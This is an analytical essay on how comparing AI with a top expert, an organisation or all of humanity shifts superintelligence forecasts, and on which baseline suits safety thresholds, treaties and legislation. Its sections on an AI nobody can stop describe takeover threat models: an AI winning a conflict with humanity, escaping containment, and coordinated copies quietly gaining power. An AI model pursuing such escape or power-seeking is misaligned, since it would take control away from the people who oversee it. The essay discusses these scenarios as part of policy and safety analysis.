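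The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, and their individual estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the best human researchers in the world without AI. This baseline is a group, but in a single occupation, whereas TED-AI has to match only individuals, but in nearly every field. An AI could therefore beat a team at one job before it matches the best individuals at all the others.

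Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He uses "superintelligence" for both this milestone and TED-AI, although the AI Futures Project reserves the term for a higher level of ability. He says careful forecasters specify which event they are dating, and lists several besides reaching a level of ability, such as when humans can no longer change the outcome and when AI is visibly in charge.

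Humans could lose control to AI before it outperforms humanity. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano is forecasting a conflict, which an AI might win with only one decisive advantage. Alexander's median is ten years after AGI for both his century-a-year AI and the point at which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. But he thinks that point could come sooner if AI became extremely good at persuasion.

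Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also treats TED-AI as superintelligence, and disputes the step from AI research to everything else. METR's report is evidence that AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually accept that this speedup could happen, but think that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. Tadepalli finds this view plausible but is not sure of it. If it is right, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive on schedule and TED-AI could still take years longer.

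| Forecast | Date | Whom the AI is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 | A team of the best AI researchers, without AI |
| TED-AI, Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | The top expert in each field |
| Superintelligence, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as Mowshowitz reports | By 2030 | Unspecified |
| AGI, Metaculus median on 4 September 2026, as a reader of the AI Futures Project reports | February 2033 | Varies by test |

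Metaculus has the latest date in the table even though many of its requirements are easier to meet. Its main AGI question requires good scores on knowledge and programming tests, a long conversation in which judges can't tell the AI from a person, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. None of this requires top-expert ability, but assembling the car takes a physical skill that TED-AI doesn't need. The Metaculus figure also predates METR's report by about two months.

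Gizmodo contrasts Mark Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight" with a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, who expect slower progress. Company leaders have the better record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been much too slow, AI experts somewhat too slow, and company leaders slightly too fast. Todd concludes that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen would have done well. Musk's revision fits this rule. In March 2024 the end of 2025 was 21 months away, and his new dates make the wait 33 to 45 months, about one and a half to two times as long.

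### Wording can matter more than the baseline

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast date changed by decades depending on the question's wording. The median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines being able to fully automate every human occupation, according to the AI Futures Project.

The answers are 69 years apart, although both questions compare machines with human workers. The later date is for occupations, which is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that beat people at every possible task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people who think about occupations picture a nurse or a judge and remember the trust and physical presence the job involves, while people who think about tasks picture something a computer could do.

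The same survey found large differences between respondents asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year and those asked for the year by which it would reach a certain probability, although the two questions are equivalent. The survey is three years old and its dates now look far too late, but people's sensitivity to wording has probably not changed much.

Individual forecasters also revise their dates by more than most of the delays between bars. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for roughly the TED-AI milestone. Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then rose to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's fell from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to January 2035 by January 2026. By April 2026, both had moved about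 a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). We can therefore learn very little about the bars by comparing one person's date for a low bar with another's for a high bar.

### A simple estimate of the delay

A calculation can separate the baseline from the forecaster's mood. Suppose that an AI matches the top expert in every field, and that outperforming a group requires X times as much capacity, meaning the total amount of expert-level work the AI can do. If capacity grows by g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, it grows by a factor of 10^(gt) in t years. Setting this equal to X gives:

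delay in years = log₁₀(X)/g

If capacity grows tenfold a year (g = 1), an AI takes four years to grow 10^4-fold, enough to go from one expert to an organisation of ten thousand. It takes nine years to grow 10^9-fold, enough to match a billion people. The humanity baseline is 100,000 times larger than the organisation baseline, but the AI reaches it only five years later.

The growth rate matters as much as the size of the group. This table uses the range of estimates for the growth of effective compute:

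| Growth in capacity per year | g | Delay for 10^4 times more capacity | Delay for 10^9 times more capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (investment stops growing, slow progress in algorithms) | 0.45 | 8.9 years | 20.1 years |
| 4.5-fold (investment stops growing) | 0.65 | 6.1 years | 13.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 22.5-fold (fast progress in algorithms) | 1.35 | 3.0 years | 6.7 years |

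These delays assume that the first expert-level AI exists as a single copy, which would be true only if one copy used all the computing power available. Its owner could more likely run a great many from the start. The world's chips could do the work of roughly 168 million full-time experts if AI at current running costs reached expert level on every task, and about 8 million under more pessimistic assumptions. The number of copies on the first day changes the delay a great deal, even at the same tenfold growth:

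| Expert equivalents on the first day | Delay until they match 30,000 experts | Delay until they match 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 years | 9.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 8 million | None | 3.0 years |
| 168 million | None | 1.7 years |

So on work that divides easily, AI could outperform a large organisation on the day it matches the top expert, and outperform humanity two or three years later. The nine-year figure applies only if expert-level AI is extremely expensive to run at first. That could be the case, since the first systems to reach a new level often use far more computing than later ones.

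Counting copies may also overstate the delay for research, where making copies faster can add more output than making more of them. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, eight billion people produce about 89,000 times as much as one person, and a single copy working 89,000 times as fast as a person would match them. That would require 89,000 times more capacity instead of eight billion times more, which takes just under five years at tenfold annual growth instead of 9.9. In general, if output grows with the number of researchers raised to the power λ, using extra capacity for speed instead of more copies multiplies the delay by λ. But current hardware can't run one copy at anything like that speed, so most of the extra capacity would have to go into more copies.

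The formula also holds the AI's ability fixed, although its developer would be training better models in the meantime.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The growth rate won't stay constant if AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. If the 1.7-fold speedup in the November forecast applied to capacity, tenfold growth would become about 50-fold. Four years would shrink to 2.4, and nine years to 5.3.

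Each improvement could then help produce the next, but may also be harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. In the model behind *AI 2027*, every doubling of the speedup from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if better choices of research direction were the only thing driving progress. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of that model's simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

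As an illustration, the next table applies those ratios to tenfold increases in capacity, and assumes that the first one takes a year:

| Time each tenfold increase takes, compared with the one before | Delay for 10^4 | Delay for 10^9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 8 months |
| The same | 4 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 times as long | 5.4 years | 20.8 years | 15 years |

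If progress accelerates this way, the baseline hardly affects the date. The total delay can never exceed 3.3 years, however many increases the AI needs, so the AI passes the organisation and then all of humanity within months. If progress slows, the choice of baseline changes the date by 15 years. So people who disagree about whether AI can improve itself quickly will also disagree about whether the definition of superintelligence matters for its date.

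The real process would probably be faster than the bottom row, because computing power also grows and AI automates coding. But the need for experiments limits the top row. In Greenblatt's model, ten times as many AI researchers without extra computing power for experiments would speed up algorithmic progress only about 3.5-fold (10^0.55). Suppose chips and investment together raise capacity 3.75-fold a year and algorithms raise it threefold, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. A 3.5-fold speedup in algorithms alone would cut the time needed for a billionfold increase in capacity from 8.6 years to 4.0, while a tenfold speedup would cut it to 1.7.

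Tadepalli argues that computing power for experiments probably drove much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a large part of the explanation, but experiments use computing power too. If Tadepalli is right, more of the acceleration came from buying chips and less from AI improving itself, so the next speedup would depend on buying more chips.

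The AI Futures Project changed its model in August because a company can't benefit from a better training method until it has trained a new model with it, which makes very fast progress less likely. To allow for unforeseen delays, Halstead also set a six-month minimum for the step from coding automation to TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations. In three-quarters of them, Halstead capped the same step at two, five or ten years, because AI that helps to design and make chips should rule out the slowest paths.

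Alexander's case for long delays rests on the time technology takes to spread through society. People find the ideas for each generation of technology by working with the previous one, which takes time. If it takes more than a year per generation, no amount of intelligence could fit a century of progress into one year. He replies that the pace has already risen enormously, since humanity discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC. He still expects this spread to be one of the limits.

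### Tasks that don't divide

The formula measures a group by how much work it can do, so it gives the wrong answer wherever extra workers don't help. On a task where only the best answer counts and luck plays little part, humanity does no better than its top expert, so the true delay is zero rather than the 9.9 years the formula gives.

The error goes the other way for averaged estimates, because adding more copies of a model barely improves them. The delay is then the time it takes to train a more accurate model. That may be impossible on questions where much of the uncertainty is pure chance. Extra copies can't shorten long experiments either.

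A definition that covers virtually all tasks has to use the longest of these delays. Suppose AI takes two years to go from surpassing the top expert to surpassing humanity as a whole on 95% of tasks, and twelve years on the rest. A definition that requires 90% of tasks gives a delay of two years, while one that requires 99% gives twelve. Alexander's threshold of 90% of fields is fairly forgiving, so anyone who wants AI to surpass the top geniuses in virtually every field should expect a longer wait than his four years.

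### The range of delays

None of these forecasters gives a date for an AI that outperforms a large organisation at virtually everything. For work that divides easily, the calculation suggests that AI would reach this baseline as soon as it passes the top-expert baseline, as long as its owner can run tens of thousands of copies from the start. If the owner could run only one copy at first, the delay would be about four and a half years at tenfold annual growth. Work that needs long experiments would take longer in either case.

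Using humanity as a whole as the baseline, rather than the best individual human, delays Musk's forecast by three to five years. Alexander's median dates are six years apart, but his later milestone is an AI that makes a century of progress in a year, so the gap includes a hundredfold margin over humanity. The formula gives a delay of two to three years if there are millions of copies on the first day, and seven to ten if there are a thousand or fewer. Strong self-improvement could cut any of these delays to months, but Alexander also gives a 25% chance that his later milestone will come more than 50 years after AGI, or never.

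Using the humanity baseline instead of the top-expert baseline plausibly delays the forecast date by one to ten years, though the delay could well be shorter or much longer. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model, had median dates for TED-AI about four years apart, so the choice of baseline affects the date about as much as the choice between these two forecasters.

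## Which baseline suits which purpose?

AI will plausibly pass the humanity baseline one to ten years after the top-expert baseline. How much that gap matters depends on the definition's purpose, because forecasters, safety teams and treaty negotiators compare AI with people for different reasons.

### An AI that nobody can stop

The reason to use humanity as the baseline is the danger of an AI that people couldn't stop even if they all worked together. The writer who proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" uses it for AI so far ahead that humanity would have to change to keep up, for instance by raising people's own intelligence or by using closely supervised AIs to guard the whole planet. The same writer thinks people could build a moderate superintelligence, one smarter than any single person but not smarter than humanity as a whole, without everyone dying. With an overwhelming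 one, the writer thinks everyone would probably die unless its goals fell within a narrow range, because it could out-plan humanity and would push any small mismatch between its goals and ours to an extreme.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the argument for a treaty against superintelligence into the claims that current techniques can reach superintelligence, that its goals would not protect human survival, and that it would gain a decisive advantage over humanity and escape containment. The claim about a decisive advantage compares the AI with humanity, so it would need separate support if the AI could outperform only individuals.

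Other people who work on AI safety accepted the danger but doubted that comparing AI with humanity identifies it. Whether an AI can overwhelm people depends on their defences as well as on its intelligence, and some individuals have conquered much of the known world despite being cleverer than their rivals in only a few ways. One critic suggested "takeover-capable AI" as a better name. The term's proposer replied that it is useful for the definition to depend on the state of the world, because this shows that people can stay safe either by not building AI above a certain level or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm.

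It is also unclear how much of humanity to count. People would never all resist at once, so an AI has to beat only those who coordinate. If one person in a hundred resisted effectively, then on work that divides easily, the AI would need a hundredth of the capacity needed to match everyone. If its capacity grew tenfold a year, it would reach that level two years sooner.

Deciding how many AIs to count is just as hard. If a million copies can coordinate, it makes more sense to compare all of them with humanity than to compare one. The proposer has a related worry that large numbers of well-controlled moderate superintelligences could steer events to gain more and more power while remaining very useful and without attacking anyone.

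Another critic wanted to separate AI that nobody can control from AI that could build such a system. People might keep the weaker AI safe by denying it the computing power to build a successor. The critic thinks it would probably succeed within months to years if it had that computing power.

According to most of these objections, an AI could become dangerous before it reaches the full humanity baseline, because it could win a conflict with humanity while still doing worse than humanity at most tasks, as in Karnofsky's scenario. The baseline therefore describes the worst case well but is a poor warning threshold.

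### A bar that people can test

An evaluator can hire top experts, give them the same task as an AI, publish both results and let critics check the comparison, but cannot do any of this with all of humanity.

The top-expert baseline also gives an earlier warning. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) argue against waiting for a clear sign of danger before stopping AI development. They say nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop a dangerous ability, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new models. While governments wait, chips spread and states may build secret data centres.

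Better algorithms make waiting even riskier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, the limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection.

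Treaties also take a long time to negotiate. Scher and colleagues note that START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, followed nine years of intermittent talks. If governments started talks when AI passed the top experts and took as long, they would use up almost all of even a ten-year gap between that point and AI outperforming humanity. If they waited until AI outperformed humanity, that time would already have passed.

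Even the earlier warning could be short. MIRI argues that in board games and in predicting protein structures, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before surpassing them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without studying human games, took three days to go from random play to beating any human player. Chess programs improved more slowly. At their average pace between 1957 and 2019, climbing from an ordinary grandmaster's rating of 2500 to Magnus Carlsen's 2804 would take about eight years. The warning could therefore last anywhere from days to years, depending on the field.

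The main weakness of the top-expert baseline is that an AI has to pass it in nearly every field. Keep the Future Human points out that even if people agreed on a "human level" for each ability, AI would be far above it in some and well below it in others. An AI could be the best hacker in the world and still fail the baseline because it negotiates badly. The baseline gives a much better warning when it is applied to one dangerous skill at a time.

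### Rivals that already exist

The organised-group baseline is the natural one for asking who will hold power once AI is very capable, because companies, governments and laboratories compete with other organisations. A drug company, for example, competes with other drug companies, not with the best chemist alive. Another reason to use this baseline is that organisations have records of what they have achieved, such as the drugs they developed or the aircraft they built.

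AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that institutions "routinely outperform individual humans". Their history therefore includes many examples of people creating, and trying to control, something more capable than any one person.

Some people think organisations are already superintelligent. Quiet Babylon's blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* takes this view. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* defends a similar one on the grounds that economists already model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are very good at getting what they aim for. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, disagreed because he reserved "superhuman" for something at least as good as people at just about every skill. Few if any companies write better novels than the best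 novelist and prove better theorems than the best mathematician.

Scott Alexander answered another version of the objection in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had argued that when technology billionaires imagine a superintelligence that will do anything to reach its goal, they are really describing capitalism. Alexander agreed that corporations and superintelligences might both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value. Facebook's employees, for example, know that offline friendships matter, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge.

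He denied that this resemblance is evidence of whether AI is dangerous. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody takes that as proof that fusion power is impossible. Several readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, and that a person can worry about both capitalism and AI. They have a point, but Alexander's reply still answers anyone who uses corporations to dismiss the risk from AI.

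In his reply, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky accepts that corporations are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, designs far better airliners than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are therefore usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee and often worse than their chief executive.

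He also lists what keeps corporations in check. Each one faces rivals, governments and trading partners made up of people who think at the same speed. Its managers can go to prison, and there are limits to what they will do to keep the company alive. A superintelligence might have no equal rivals and no human managers, and might think much faster. If an AI worked ten times as fast as people, a three-year lawsuit would give it the equivalent of thirty years to prepare its next move. Experience with controlling companies is therefore weak evidence that people could control such an AI.

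These replies work because a definition of superintelligence requires breadth. Without that requirement, Boeing would already pass the top-expert baseline on aircraft design alone. The organised-group baseline rules out companies more simply, because it already includes the best that companies could do.

### Forecasts and safety thresholds

A forecasting question needs an answer that people with opposite views of AI will accept when it closes. The top-expert baseline fits best, if the question specifies the year of the human performance, the share of tasks and the time allowed. Metaculus, for example, compares AI with the best humans of 2021. A question about outperforming humanity might never be resolved, because there is no human result to compare the AI with. The nearest alternative is to ask about a visible consequence, such as Alexander's century of technology in one year, but the answer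 would also depend on how quickly society adopts inventions.

A safety threshold has to trigger while people can still respond. It should therefore depend on how long the response takes and on the ability that makes the AI dangerous. Top-expert performance on a short list of skills, such as hacking and AI research, meets both needs. AI research belongs on the list because the critic distinguishes AI that nobody can control from AI that could build it. Scher and colleagues likewise want to stop progress before any system can automate AI research.

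The right baseline also depends on what happens when an AI exceeds it. If the AI then undergoes more testing, a false alarm does little harm, and the baseline can be as low as a competent professional. If the company must delete the model, a low baseline would lead to the loss of many useful systems.

Thresholds for human oversight are an exception. Teams do the monitoring, so a real organised group is a better baseline than the best single reviewer.

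### Laws and treaties

A law needs a test that inspectors can apply before any harm happens and that can withstand legal challenge. The humanity baseline fails that requirement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody could safely test for, so it has inspectors check training compute instead. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, and assumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

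The comparison with humanity explains the treaty's purpose, but the treaty is enforced through limits on training compute, which don't refer to human ability. As a result, the limits also cover systems that nobody thinks could destroy humanity. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted computing to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. A looser limit would allow too much. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a limit set there would have allowed them. Because better algorithms keep weakening any such limit, the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

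An American bill uses human baselines much more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. A press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described its target as "machines humans cannot control". The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two tests, and a system that meets either one is illegal:

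- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The ability test is much easier to meet than "machines humans cannot control" suggests. A system only has to match humans, the summary doesn't specify which humans count, and a range can be broad without including nearly everything. A prosecutor could point to GPT-5.4, which won or tied most of its comparisons with human professionals in GDPval. News coverage made the test sound harder to meet. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which leaves out systems that only match it.

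Either test is sufficient, so the disempowerment test matters only for AI that is dangerous without being broadly capable, such as a program that only attacks computer networks. It also mixes two baselines, the US government and humanity. The US government is a single organisation, so an AI might be able to undermine it long before it could disempower humanity.

The bill's third threshold is lower still. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

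The bill permanently bans superintelligence and temporarily pauses advanced AI until a new federal department can review and approve systems. If the ban already covers the leading models, which people who think a late trigger is useless may see as the point of the bill, the department will have few advanced systems left to approve. A higher bar for the permanent ban and a lower one for the pause would fit the bill's design better.

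Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason objects that the original bill uses the term once and never defines it. A top-expert baseline could help define it. For example, a bill could ban any system that, without human help, can run a whole AI research project as well as the best researchers at the leading companies. Evaluators could test for that, but they would need to set a time limit and decide who judges the results.

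### What a company says it is building

A company's stated goal should let outsiders judge how close the company is to achieving it and what would change if it succeeded. MIRI describes the leading companies' goal as AI that can do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. This baseline is an individual human, which makes the product sound like a very good employee.

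A revenue target is easier to measure. Keep the Future Human reports that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of ability. Apple earns more than that from phones, and a company with a real superintelligence might keep it for its own use and sell nothing.

The organised-group baseline suits company goals best. Organisations produce the benefits that companies promise, such as new medicines and faster science, and a company that can run millions of expert-level copies of an AI is building something closer to an organisation than to an employee. Scientists could check a goal such as "Our system will do in one year what a thousand-person laboratory does in ten" against the laboratory's record. Using this baseline would also give governments fairer notice, since an AI that can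 outperform any organisation can outperform the agencies that regulate its owner.
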